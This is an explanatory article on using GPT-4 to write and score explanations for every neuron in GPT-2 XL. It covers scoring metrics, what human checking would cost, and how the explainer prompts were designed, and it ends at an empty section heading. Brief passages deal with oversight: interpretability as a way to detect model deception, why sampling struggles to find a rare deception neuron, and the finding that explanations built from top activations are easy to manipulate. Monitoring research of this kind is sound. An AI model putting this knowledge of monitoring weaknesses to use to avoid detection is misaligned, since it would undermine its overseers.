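# Explaining every neuron in GPT-2 XL by machine, and checking the explanations at scale

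## Neurons, GPT-2 XL and the idea of a written explanation

A language model is a program that reads text and predicts what comes next. Its behaviour depends on millions or billions of numerical settings, called parameters, which an automatic training process adjusts. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out what those settings do. In May 2023 a team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published one of the field's largest experiments. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had the company's best model, GPT-4, write a short English explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older model. GPT-4 also did most of the grading, because there were too many explanations for people to check. How far the explanations can be trusted therefore depends on how reliable the grades are.

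### Tokens, layers and activations

GPT-2 XL is the largest of the four models that Radford, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019). It has 1,542 million parameters and was trained on about 8 million web documents. It reads text as tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257 entries. Byte pair encoding builds this vocabulary by repeatedly merging chunks that often appear next to each other, so a common word ends up as one token while a rarer word stays in pieces. For example, GPT-2 XL splits "magenta" into "mag" and "enta", and "doorknob" into "do", "ork" and "nob"; both words come from the test sentences in Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. Because the model processes text token by token, a neuron can respond to part of a word.

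The model turns each token into a list of 1,600 numbers and passes the lists through 48 layers. Each layer has the standard structure described in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). An attention block moves information between tokens, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, also called a feed-forward layer, processes each token's list separately. Each block adds its results to the token's list. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every possible next token.

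Neurons sit in the middle of the MLP block. The block first multiplies the 1,600 incoming numbers by a table of weights to produce a longer list of 6,400. It then puts each of the 6,400 numbers through a fixed curve, which lets large positive values pass almost unchanged and flattens large negative ones to nearly zero. A second multiplication brings the list back down to 1,600. A neuron is one position in the long middle list, and its activation on a token is the number at that position after the curve:

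*a* = *g*(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the incoming list, *w* is the neuron's set of 1,600 input weights, *b* is a constant and *g* is the curve. Researchers say a neuron "fires" on a token when *a* is clearly above zero. The block multiplies *a* by the neuron's fixed set of output weights and adds the result to the running list, which is the only way the neuron affects the rest of the model.

The middle list is four times as long as the running list, so each layer has 4 × 1,600 = 6,400 neurons, and the 48 layers together have 48 × 6,400 = 307,200. Each neuron has an activation on every token. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that the OpenAI team worked with excerpts of 64 tokens. One excerpt therefore produces nearly 20 million activations across the model.

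The individual positions in this list are special because the curve acts on each of the 6,400 numbers separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call this a privileged basis and generally reserve the word "neuron" for it. The list of numbers that stands for a word when it enters a model is different. One could scramble that list with any reversible transformation and undo the scrambling in the next set of weights, and the model would behave exactly as before, so there is no reason to expect its individual positions to mean anything. A privileged basis gives a neuron a chance of having a meaning of its own, but doesn't guarantee it.

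### What an explanation claims

In this project, an explanation is a short phrase about what makes a neuron activate. For one neuron in GPT-2 XL, GPT-4 wrote "days of the week". Huang and colleagues, who audited the explanations a few months after their release, treated each phrase as a testable claim that the neuron's activation is above zero on the strings of text the phrase describes, and on no others. The neuron activated for a sentence about a music class on Wednesday evening, which is consistent with the claim, but other sentences exposed errors. The neuron did not activate for a sentence that began with "Thursday", and it did activate for one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, which the phrase gives no reason to expect.

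This yes-or-no reading is one way to make the claim precise. OpenAI's scoring used a more detailed prediction, the strength of firing on every token. Either way, somebody has to decide what the phrase covers, because "days of the week" alone does not settle whether "Tues" or "weekend" counts.

Even if the phrase were exactly right, it would describe only when the neuron fires. It would not explain which computations in earlier layers raise its activation, or whether those computations track a word's meaning, its spelling or just the words that tend to come before it. It also would not explain how the firing affects the model's output. The firing might make "morning" a more likely next word, prepare for a date, or have no measurable effect.

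OpenAI acknowledged both gaps when it announced the work. Its example was a neuron that activates on periods. Such a neuron might indicate that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, and the same explanation would fit both. OpenAI also warned that an explanation that leaves out causes and describes only a correlation between text and activation could score well and still do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text.

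A later experiment on a different model shows how much a description of when neurons fire can leave out about their effect. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, studied Llama-3.1-8B, an openly available model from Meta. They found six neurons, spread over six layers, that promote words starting with a vowel after the article "an". Of the prompts on which the full group passed their causal tests, 99.7% ended in "an". A label such as "the word 'an'" would describe very well where the group matters but leave out what it does. When the researchers switched off all six neurons, the model's predictions changed substantially on most such prompts. Switching off any one of them did almost no damage, because the others made up for it. So a neuron can have an accurate label and belong to a group that matters,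 yet have almost no effect alone. Huang and colleagues distinguish more generally between information that a model encodes and information that it uses.

### Neurons with several meanings

A short phrase cannot accurately describe many neurons, because they are polysemantic, meaning that they activate on several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. One neuron in an image model responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages browsers use to fetch web pages) and Korean text. An explanation of the second neuron must either list all of these or leave some out. The forum post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* traces this concern to a 2013 study of vision models, which found single neurons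 no easier to interpret than random mixtures of neurons.

The leading explanation for this is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons. It can do so by giving each property a particular mixture of neurons, or direction in the space of activations, instead of its own neuron. In a space of 6,400 dimensions, only 6,400 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but vastly more can be nearly perpendicular. Because these directions overlap slightly, the presence of one property makes others look slightly present too. This interference matters less if most properties are rare, since two of them seldom occur together. Elhage and colleagues produced superposition in very small networks, including one that had to represent five properties with two numbers. When the properties were common, the network represented only the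 two most important. As they became rarer, it began to represent more of them, with some interference. A neuron in such a network is part of many mixtures and fires for all of them.

Superposition may not be the only cause of polysemantic neurons, because Bricken and colleagues show that a neuron can become polysemantic without it. Suppose a model has a single neuron that either fires or does not, and there are four equally common situations, A to D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only in A, the model can predict the right token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability equally among three tokens. Its average loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training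 therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. The team had also tried to build models whose neurons each had one meaning by forcing very few to be active at once, and concluded from these attempts that the approach would not work for language models.

They turned to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that leaves the model unchanged. An SAE is a small additional network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active units from a large dictionary of units, called features. Bricken and colleagues applied it to a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of up to 131,072 features, and found that the features came much closer than the neurons to having one meaning each. Chen (2026) recounts in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that much of the field then moved from explaining neurons to explaining features, and kept using OpenAI's procedure. The need for automation grew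 because an autoencoder can have millions of features, too many for people to interpret one by one, as Paulo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

Recent work has renewed the case for studying neurons. Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons between neurons and features were wrong to measure the MLP block at its output, after the second multiplication has mixed the neurons together. They looked for the smallest set of units that would explain how a model matches a verb to its subject, and found that this set was about 100 times smaller when they used neuron activations rather than the block's outputs. With a better method of ranking neurons by importance, about 200 were enough for a nearly perfect explanation, which put neurons on par with SAE features. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Piotrowski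 (2026) examined transcoders, which are learned substitutes for an MLP block with sparse features of their own, and found that many of those features closely match a single neuron. In late layers, these matching features account for over half of the feature activations.

These results make it harder to dismiss neurons as the wrong thing to explain, but they don't show that a single phrase can explain a neuron. A few hundred neurons can carry out a task together while each also takes part in a dozen others. The groups that Shilov and colleagues found could account for even one layer's contribution on only 10.3% of the prompts they tested, so a great deal is either not organised in small groups or not yet discovered.

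### How the project worked, and what it was for

Researchers had long inspected neurons by hand, looking through the inputs that activated each one most. In one case they found a single neuron that tracked the sentiment of a text. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues had already automated the description of neurons in vision models in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). Their system, MILAN, learned to describe neurons from about 60,000 human annotations of image regions.

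OpenAI's version needed no such collection, because GPT-4 could already describe what a set of texts had in common. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, distinguish three roles. The subject model is the one under study, here GPT-2 XL. The explainer, GPT-4, receives text excerpts and one neuron's activations on them, and writes the explanation. The simulator, also GPT-4, receives the explanation and new text without the activations, and predicts the neuron's activation on each token. Comparing the predicted activations with the real ones yields a score, which is high when the two rise and fall together. For the neuron labelled "days of the week", a simulator would presumably predict strong activation on "Thursday", and any such sentence in the test text would lower the score.

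Nick Cammarata had the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons, and William Saunders devised the first version of the simulation and scoring. OpenAI presented the result as part of its plan for alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human values and intentions. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) had named three pillars of this work: training models on human feedback, training them to help people evaluate AI, and training them to do alignment research themselves. The neuron project belonged to the third. It appealed to OpenAI partly because it would improve without much further effort, since a more capable explainer should write better explanations. In the same 2022 document, OpenAI admitted that it was underinvesting in interpretability.

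The long-term aim was safety. A model's outputs may not show whether it relies on biased shortcuts or engages in deception, and OpenAI hoped eventually to interpret its largest models well enough to detect such problems before and after deployment. In its announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly and that the techniques needed much more work before they could reveal behaviour like dishonesty.

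How far to trust the neuron labels depends partly on an assumption in OpenAI's 2022 plan, that judging alignment research would be substantially easier than producing it. OpenAI expected this to let people spend more and more of their time reviewing what AI systems had done. In the neuron project, however, GPT-4 also did most of the reviewing, because 307,200 explanations are too many for a research team to check against the evidence.

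## What it costs to have people check explanations

Bills and colleagues said they automated the work because having people inspect neurons by hand "doesn't scale well" to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. GPT-2 XL is far smaller. Whether people could have checked its 307,200 explanations depends on how much work each check takes, how accurate the result must be and how it will be used.

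### Why the strongest examples are not enough

One way to check the label "days of the week" is to read the texts on which the neuron fires most strongly and see whether each mentions a day. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, call this perhaps the most common way to evaluate such labels, often with paid crowd workers as judges. They show that it measures only recall, which is the share of inputs activating the neuron that the explanation covers. It doesn't measure precision, which is the share of inputs matching the explanation that activate the neuron.

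The formulas make the gap visible. For each input *i* in a test collection, let *aᵢ* be 1 if the neuron's activation is high and 0 if not, and let *cᵢ* be 1 if the input contains what the explanation describes and 0 if not. Then:

recall = Σ *aᵢcᵢ* / Σ *aᵢ*

precision = Σ *aᵢcᵢ* / Σ *cᵢ*

Recall needs *cᵢ* only for inputs where the neuron fires, so a rater who sees only the strongest examples can provide every value required. But the denominator of precision counts every input that matches the explanation, including those where the neuron didn't fire, which the rater has never seen.

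Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and an imaginary neuron that fires only on pets. Their table also gives the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pictures where the neuron fires and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these is true.

| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
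|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Labelling a "pet" neuron "animal" doesn't lower recall, because broadening a label never does. By recall alone, "text" would be a perfect label for every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Precision has the opposite weakness, since a label that is too narrow can still score perfectly. The researchers tested 18 scoring measures by making correct labels too narrow in one test and too broad in the other. A reliable measure's score should fall in both tests. Only five measures passed, including IoU and the ordinary (Pearson) correlation.

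A proper check therefore takes more work. After deciding what the explanation covers, the person needs inputs from the neuron's whole range, from its strongest activations down to zero, and has to judge whether the concept is present in each. Ideally they do this without seeing the activations, which could sway them. Their judgements can then be compared with the activations. Since many neurons are inactive on most inputs, the person spends most of their time on examples that don't activate the neuron, looking for the few that should have if the explanation were right.

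The largest human study of this kind suggests how much relying on the strongest examples can exaggerate how well people understand a unit, the counterpart of a neuron. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses about 767 units in nine image models. Participants saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, with no written explanation, and then picked which of two new images activated it more. They were right about 80% of the time when all the images were photographs, compared with 50% for guessing.

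In that version of the test, the two new images came from the extreme ends of the unit's range. The researchers repeated the test for two of the models with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply; participants had learned what the top of the range looked like, but much less about the rest. Their accuracy on a unit in the easy test was also a poor predictor of how much it would drop in a harder one.

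### What full labelling costs

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, worked out the price of checking the whole range. Their study also concerns image models, and it scores an explanation by the correlation between activations and human labels:

*ρ* = (1/*N*) Σ *āᵢ c̄ᵢ*

*N* is the number of images in the collection. *āᵢ* is the neuron's activation on image *i*, minus its average over the collection and divided by its standard deviation. *c̄ᵢ* is the label for image *i*, rescaled in the same way. The product of *āᵢ* and *c̄ᵢ* is positive when activation and label are both above average or both below it, and negative when one is above and the other below. A perfect match gives a score of 1, and an unrelated label gives about 0. OpenAI's simulation score is also a correlation, but it uses GPT-4's predictions instead of human labels.

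The team hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each task showed an explanation and 15 images, and the worker clicked the images that contained the concept. A task cost $0.06 including fees, or 0.4 cents per image. Checking one explanation of one neuron on a collection of 50,000 images, with three workers per image, takes 150,000 judgements and costs $600.

Paid workers also make many mistakes. The team compared their answers with the known contents of the images and estimated that about 23% were wrong. That error rate makes the labels nearly useless for rare concepts. If 10 images out of 10,000 contain the concept, a worker who errs 23% of the time will correctly flag about 8 of them, but will also flag about 2,300 of the others. Taking the majority vote of three independent workers cuts the error rate to about 13%, which still leaves about 1,340 false flags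 and only 9 true ones. A perfect explanation of a neuron that fired on exactly those 10 images should score 1, but with the majority-vote labels it would score about 0.07.

This calculation assumes that workers make mistakes equally often on every image. They probably make fewer mistakes on an image that looks nothing like the concept, so the real damage should be smaller. The team tried a model in which the error rate varied by image, but it gave slightly worse results than one with a single rate, possibly because nine ratings per image were too few to estimate the differences.

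### How to buy fewer judgements

The obvious economy is to label a random sample of the images, but rare concepts defeat this too. If 10 images in 10,000 contain the concept, a random sample of 180 will miss all of them about five times out of six. *Beyond Top Activations* instead uses importance sampling, which deliberately draws informative images more often and then corrects for having done so. In the notation above, the estimate from a sample of *n* images is:

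*ρ̂* = (1/*n*) Σ [*p*(*xᵢ*)/*q*(*xᵢ*)] *āᵢ c̄ᵢ*

The sum covers only the sampled images. If every image were equally likely to be drawn, the chance of drawing image *xᵢ* would be *p*(*xᵢ*) = 1/*N*, while *q*(*xᵢ*) is its chance under the study's sampling method. An image that is ten times as likely to be drawn under *q* as under *p* counts a tenth as much, so the oversampling doesn't distort the result. Calculating *c̄ᵢ* also requires the average and standard deviation of the labels, which are unknown at the start and have to be estimated too.

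The best choice of *q* is proportional to the size of *āᵢ c̄ᵢ*, since the images with the largest products contribute most to the correlation. Nobody knows the labels before the workers supply them, so the team used guesses from SigLIP, an inexpensive model that rates how well an image matches a phrase:

*q*(*x*) = 0.8 *q*SigLIP(*x*) + 0.2 *p*(*x*)

The 20% share for plain random sampling gives every image some chance of selection, even when SigLIP is badly wrong about it. It also limits each image's weight to five times the normal weight. With this method, the team needed about one-thirteenth as many images to reach the same accuracy.

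Their second economy concerns the noise. Majority voting treats a two-to-one split as a definite yes, which makes little sense if the concept is rare and workers often err. The team used Bayes' rule to turn the votes into a probability instead. If *s* out of *m* workers say yes, the probability that the concept is really there is:

*P* = *π*(1 − *η*)ˢ*η*ᵐ⁻ˢ / [*π*(1 − *η*)ˢ*η*ᵐ⁻ˢ + (1 − *π*)*η*ˢ(1 − *η*)ᵐ⁻ˢ]

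*η* is the workers' error rate, 0.23, and *π* is the probability, before any votes, that the concept is present. The first product measures how well the votes fit the concept being present, and the last measures how well they fit it being absent. With *π* set to 0.05, three yes votes out of three give a probability of about 66%, and two out of three give only 15%. The estimate uses these probabilities as its labels. Taking *π* from SigLIP separately for each image worked best. Aggregating the votes this way reduced the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about three.

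The two methods together cut the cost about 40-fold. In the final study, three workers judged 180 images for each explanation, which makes 540 judgements and costs $2.16. The team rated 1,000 neuron-explanation pairs for $2,160, and estimates that random sampling with majority votes would have cost around $90,000. The drop from $600 to $2.16 is much larger than 40-fold because $600 pays for labelling every image, while $2.16 pays only for enough labels to make an estimate. The expected error of that estimate is about 20% of the true correlation when using SigLIP's prior and 25% when using the fixed prior. If the true score is 0.20, a typical estimate would be off by 0.04 or 0.05.

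The cheap version is less of a human check than it seems, because SigLIP helps choose which images people see and, in the best variant, also affects how much their votes count. It also saves less where SigLIP is weak. In a simulation with 180 images per neuron, guided sampling cut the average error from 68% to 9% for concepts that SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, but only from 27.1% to 26.8% for concepts it could barely recognise. An independent human opinion would be worth most for the second group. In the team's own tests, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 800 human judgements per explanation made without its help, which would cost more than $2.16.

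The study's results still show why explanations should be checked across the whole range of activations. The best of the five explanation methods reached an average correlation of only about 0.2. Two newer methods that use language models to write the explanations did no better than simpler ones. The researchers attribute this partly to the newer methods' focus on strongly activating images, a weakness that checking only the top examples would have hidden.

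### The bill for GPT-2 XL

These prices allow a rough estimate for OpenAI's 307,200 explanations, but it is only illustrative because the prices come from studies of images and GPT-2 XL processes text. The table also includes the price of the forced-choice test that Zimmermann and colleagues used. They estimated that covering the roughly 7,000 units of the image model GoogLeNet would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000, or $3.57 per unit. The last row assumes one person spends five minutes on each neuron at $15 an hour, the rate the researchers in that study aimed to pay participants.

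| Type of check | Cost per neuron | Working time per neuron | Cost for 307,200 neurons | Working time for 307,200 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 images, three workers each | $600 | 42 hours | $184 million | 12.8 million hours |
| 180 selected images, three workers each | $2.16 | 9 minutes | $664,000 | 46,000 hours |
| Forced choice between two images, 30 responses | $3.57 | 8 minutes | $1.1 million | 43,000 hours |
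| One person, five minutes | $1.25 | 5 minutes | $384,000 | 25,600 hours |

Complete labelling is not feasible. The other rows are expensive, but a large company could pay for any of them once. A total of 25,600 hours is about 13 years of full-time work for one person, or three months for a staff of 50.

These figures are probably too low for text, though. The Mechanical Turk workers needed about one second per image. An excerpt of 64 tokens, the length OpenAI used, contains roughly 50 words and takes about 12 seconds to read. At that speed, 540 judgements take 1.8 hours instead of nine minutes, and the total for GPT-2 XL rises to about 550,000 hours. That would cost $6.6 million in wages at the image workers' estimated earnings of $12 an hour. The five-minute check would cover about 25 excerpts, far too few to find rare exceptions. A careful rater would also have to judge each token, not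 just the whole excerpt. Nobody has shown that 180 excerpts would be enough for text.

Quality control raises the cost. Zimmermann and colleagues accepted only experienced workers with approval rates of at least 99%, gave them practice rounds and included obvious questions to catch inattention. Of the 133,310 trials they collected, 76,000 passed all the checks. Crowd workers also lack the expertise to check some explanations, such as those that require recognising a programming language or a legal phrase. A study that relies on non-experts may therefore favour simple explanations over accurate ones.

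### When a sample is enough

Much of this expense is unnecessary for estimating how good the explanations are on average. The precision of an average depends on how many neurons are in the sample and how much their scores vary, and hardly at all on how many neurons the model has. Zimmermann and colleagues planned their study on this basis. In a pilot, two models differed by 10 percentage points in the share of correct answers, with a standard deviation of 15 points between units. They calculated that they would need about 86 units per model to detect a difference of that size reliably. They settled on 84, with 30 responses for each, so that the responses divided evenly among 63 participants.

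If scores in GPT-2 XL varied by a similar amount, with a standard deviation of 0.15, a random sample of about 865 neurons would be enough to estimate the average score to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. At $2.16 per neuron, that would cost less than $1,900. If reading text made the work 12 times as expensive, the total would be about $22,400, which is still a modest research budget.

Researchers who study sparse autoencoders already work this way, with even smaller samples. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), people rated the interpretability of 150 features from one language model and 192 from another. They saw the features in random order and mostly didn't know which type of autoencoder each one came from. *SAEExplainer* (2026) had three annotators judge 50 features each. For each feature, they read an explanation and chose which of two texts activated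 the feature. With the best method, they were right for an average of 43.67 of the 50 features. The wrong text was always close in meaning to the right one, so even this small test catches some explanations that are too broad.

Collecting more ratings cannot remove an error that affects all of them. *Beyond Top Activations* reports that the winning method's average correlation on one of the two models was 0.12 using majority votes and 0.25 after combining the same votes with SigLIP's prior. The method ranked first either way. A human sample is therefore more reliable for ranking two ways of writing explanations than for measuring how good either one is.

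Sampling also fails when someone needs to know about a particular neuron, because an average score for GPT-2 XL does not show whether the label on neuron 4,000 in layer 30 is right. If an investigation has already identified the relevant neurons, people can check just those. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to account for how a model matches verbs to subjects, and 200 checks at $2.16 each cost $432. But if the search for those neurons relies on the labels, it may miss a neuron whose label is wrong.

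The hardest case is a search for something rare and dangerous, such as a neuron involved in deception. If GPT-2 XL had exactly one, a random sample of 865 neurons would have a 0.3% chance of including it, and raising that chance to 95% would mean checking 95% of the model. If there were ten, a 95% chance of including at least one would still require about 80,000 checks. Finding none in a sample of 865 would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with about 1,000 in the rest of the model. Even checking every neuron would help only if the explanations were good enough to reveal a dangerous one and the raters were good enough to recognise it.

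So people can keep pace when the task is to measure average quality. The claim that they cannot is much stronger for labelling or searching everything, and it gets stronger with each newly trained model, because the old labels do not carry over to the new model's neurons. Every million sparse autoencoder features would add $2.16 million and 150,000 hours, even at the image price.

People also have to repeat the labelling within a single model. OpenAI raised its scores by having GPT-4 think of counterexamples and revise its explanations, but each revision changes which inputs the explanation covers, so the old human labels no longer fit. Researchers can avoid some of this work by labelling a collection of inputs once for a fixed list of concepts and reusing the labels for every neuron, as earlier work on image models did. GPT-4 isn't limited to a fixed list and can write a new explanation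 for each neuron, which then needs its own labels.

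## Getting a language model to write the explanation

GPT-4 receives text with the neuron's activation beside each token, and must infer what the tokens with high activations have in common. It has no direct access to GPT-2 XL. The explanation depends heavily on which texts GPT-4 is given.

### From activations to a phrase

OpenAI ran GPT-2 XL over 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, the team picked the five excerpts with the strongest activation on any single token, according to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*. Atkinson and Feucht instead give 50,000 excerpts and the top 20. By Lee and colleagues' figures, the explainer receives 320 of 3.84 million tokens, or one in 12,000.

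Raw activations are long decimals, and their range differs from neuron to neuron. OpenAI therefore set negative activations to zero and rescaled the rest to whole numbers from 0 to 10:

scaled activation = 10 × max(*a*, 0) / *a*max

Here *a* is the activation on one token and *a*max is the neuron's highest recorded activation. For a neuron that peaks at 8.0, an activation of 8.0 becomes 10, 4.1 becomes 5, and both 0.3 and −0.1 become 0. Cutting off the negative values loses little information, because GPT-2's activation curve never drops below about −0.17. The rescaling loses more, because very weak firing disappears and a neuron that peaks at 0.8 looks the same as one that peaks at 8.

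The prompt starts with instructions and a few worked examples, which are other neurons' activations followed by good explanations. These show GPT-4 how long and how specific its answer should be. The new neuron comes last. Here is a made-up version of that last part, with two very short excerpts:

```
Excerpt 1
The          0
office       0
closes       0
early        0
on           1
Friday      10
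afternoon    2

Excerpt 2
We           0
met          0
every        0
Monday       8
last         0
spring       0

This neuron activates on
```

GPT-4 completes the sentence with "days of the week", and that phrase becomes the neuron's explanation. "Weekdays" and "names of days and months" fit the numbers just as well, because neither excerpt contains a weekend day or a month. The 0 beside "spring" is evidence against "words about time".

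### Which excerpts to show

Atkinson and Feucht report that OpenAI found strongly activating excerpts led to better explanations than random ones. Most neurons are inactive on most text, so the activations on a random excerpt are often all zero.

The drawback is that the excerpts can leave out the rest of the neuron's range. If a neuron fires at 8 on academic citations and at 6 on Korean text, all five excerpts may be citations. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) also cites research showing that explanations based only on the highest activations are easy to manipulate. It proposes describing the whole range instead, to try to make manipulation harder.

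Another option is to include texts on which the neuron is silent. The pipeline in *The Birth of Knowledge* (2025) gives the explainer equal numbers of activating and silent texts and prompts it for a concept found only in the activating ones. It then tests the label on new texts and discards the unit if the label's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is too low. Silent texts help most when they closely resemble the activating ones. For example, a silent text that mentions January is evidence for "days of the week" over "names of days and months", while a silent text about football is consistent with both.

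van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much these choices affect the final scores. They worked with sparse autoencoder features from two language models, using about 250 features per experiment, and varied one part of the pipeline at a time. Their measure was the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score when the pipeline changes, and about 0 if a feature's old score is no guide to its new one.

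For simulation scores, a new random draw of activating examples gave −0.02 on one model and −0.05 on the other. Switching the explainer between Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini gave 0.57 and 0.44, and rewording the explanations gave 0.86 and 0.93. The choice of examples mattered far more than the wording of the explanations. However, much of this variation may come from the scoring, because the explanations remained similar in meaning even when their scores changed a lot.

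Prompt length partly limited the number of excerpts. OpenAI's format takes about four times as many tokens as the text itself, so five excerpts need nearly 1,300. With the instructions and worked examples, the prompt averaged 2,338 tokens, and most of the models Lee and colleagues used could handle only about 4,096. Newer models accept much longer prompts, so cost is now the main limit.

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing neurons and features, still offers both long and short formats. Its *oai_token-act-pair* is OpenAI's format with support for newer models. Its *np_max-act* is a simpler prompt that shows the most strongly activating token with 24 tokens of text around it and forces the explainer to be brief. Shorter windows leave room for more examples but can cut off the context that a neuron responds to.

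### Simpler prompts

Lee and colleagues suspected that the number after every token in OpenAI's format made the text hard to follow, for language models as well as people. They compared this format with four alternatives on GPT-2 XL, using the same worked examples. "Highly activating" here means in roughly the top 10%.

| Prompt | How it shows activations | Tokens | Simulation score, GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 | Human rating out of 5, GPT-3.5 / GPT-4 |
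|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A number after every token | 2,338 | 0.096 / 0.121 | 3.49 / 4.37 |
| Summary | Plain text, then a list of highly activating tokens | 959 | 0.125 / 0.124 | 4.31 / 4.40 |
| Highlight | Brackets around highly activating tokens | 886 | 0.113 / 0.124 | 4.05 / 4.27 |
| Highlight and summary | Brackets and a list | 1,032 | 0.124 / 0.119 | 4.20 / 4.35 |
| Values, highlight and summary | Brackets and a list with activation values | 1,360 | 0.109 / 0.122 | 3.84 / 4.31 |

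The two models in the table wrote the explanations. Their scores come from randomly chosen neurons, 960 for GPT-3.5 and 480 for GPT-4. A GPT-3.5 model ran all the simulations. For the human ratings, five of the researchers judged explanations of neurons that OpenAI had explained fairly well, without knowing which prompt had produced each explanation.

With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, every alternative prompt did better than the original, and Summary did best. The version with activation values contained as much information as the original but did worse than the plain list. The researchers concluded that explainers perform worse when prompts are too complex. GPT-4 handled complexity better, with no statistically significant differences between the prompts overall. The original prompt did best with GPT-4 on neurons that already had good scores, but this comparison was biased because OpenAI had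 obtained those scores with GPT-4 and the original prompt.

The improvement in quality had already disappeared with GPT-4, so it is now mostly of historical interest. Summary still needs less input than the original prompt. For all 307,200 neurons, it takes 295 million input tokens, compared with about 718 million for the original.

### Why explanations come out too broad

Leo Gao, a member of the OpenAI team, first noticed that the explanations were often too broad. This is likely when GPT-4 is shown only excerpts on which the neuron fires, because a broad phrase will fit all of them and the zero activations rule out only the words that happen to be nearby. Polysemantic neurons make the problem worse. When one excerpt is about citations and the next is in Korean, the only short phrase that covers both may be as vague as "specialised text".

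OpenAI tried to correct this by revising the explanations. GPT-4 proposed possible counterexamples, the team measured the neuron's activations on them, and GPT-4 rewrote the explanation using the results. Bills and colleagues report that this raised scores. For the made-up neuron above, GPT-4 might propose sentences about Sunday and January. If the neuron fired on Sunday but not on January, the results would fit "days of the week" but neither alternative.

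Revision can correct only the mistakes that the explainer tests for. For the real "days of the week" neuron, GPT-4 could well have tested "Thursday", but nothing about the phrase would lead anyone to test the sentence about Philadelphia. Counterexamples drawn from the explanation are good at exposing poor precision, but finding poor recall requires searching texts the explanation doesn't mention.

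*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* offers a more systematic version. It selects sentences that don't activate the feature but closely resemble those that do, so that an overly broad explanation is more likely to fail on them. It also has the explainer write explanations as separate components, and explores several lines of revision in a tree.

### Splitting a neuron into several meanings

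For a polysemantic neuron, even the best single phrase may be a poor explanation. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, let each neuron have several. Their system works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the neuron's strongest excerpts and writes long, inclusive explanations that mention every plausible cause of the firing.
2. GPT-4o splits these into single statements, each beginning with words such as "This neuron activates when".
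3. A clustering program groups statements with similar meanings and keeps the most central statement from each group.
4. GPT-4o rewrites each of these statements up to five times. In each round it produces eight candidates, and a simulator based on Llama-3.1-8B picks the one that best predicts the neuron's activations.

The team tested four layers in each of three models, using the 200 most frequently active neurons in each layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the system found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 in the smaller Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. The rewriting step raised the average correlation between predicted and real activations in every layer, by about 0.05 in Llama and 0.06 to 0.10 in the other two models. In layer 5 of Llama, for example, it rose from 0.453 to 0.508.

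These numbers support rewriting, but they don't show that splitting helps, because the main comparison was with a version of the system that lacked only the last step and still gave each neuron several explanations. The only comparison with a method that writes one description per neuron is a set of side-by-side examples. Frequently active neurons may also be unusual. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 40 candidates tends to raise the score even if some of the differences are noise.

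In one of the paper's worked examples, GPT-4o's first explanation for neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama was about words such as "calculate" and "compute". The system then produced 16 statements and reduced them to six final explanations, none of which mentions calculation. Three of the six overlap, as they all concern the "#" sign or the start of a comment in computer code. One of these three also mentions odd uses of double curly braces. Elsewhere in the paper, such braces mark the tokens on which a neuron fires, so GPT-4o seems to have mistaken the researchers' markings for part of the text. Anyone who highlights tokens in a prompt should check for this error, and should be wary of counting each explanation as a separate meaning.

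### Describing what a unit does to the output

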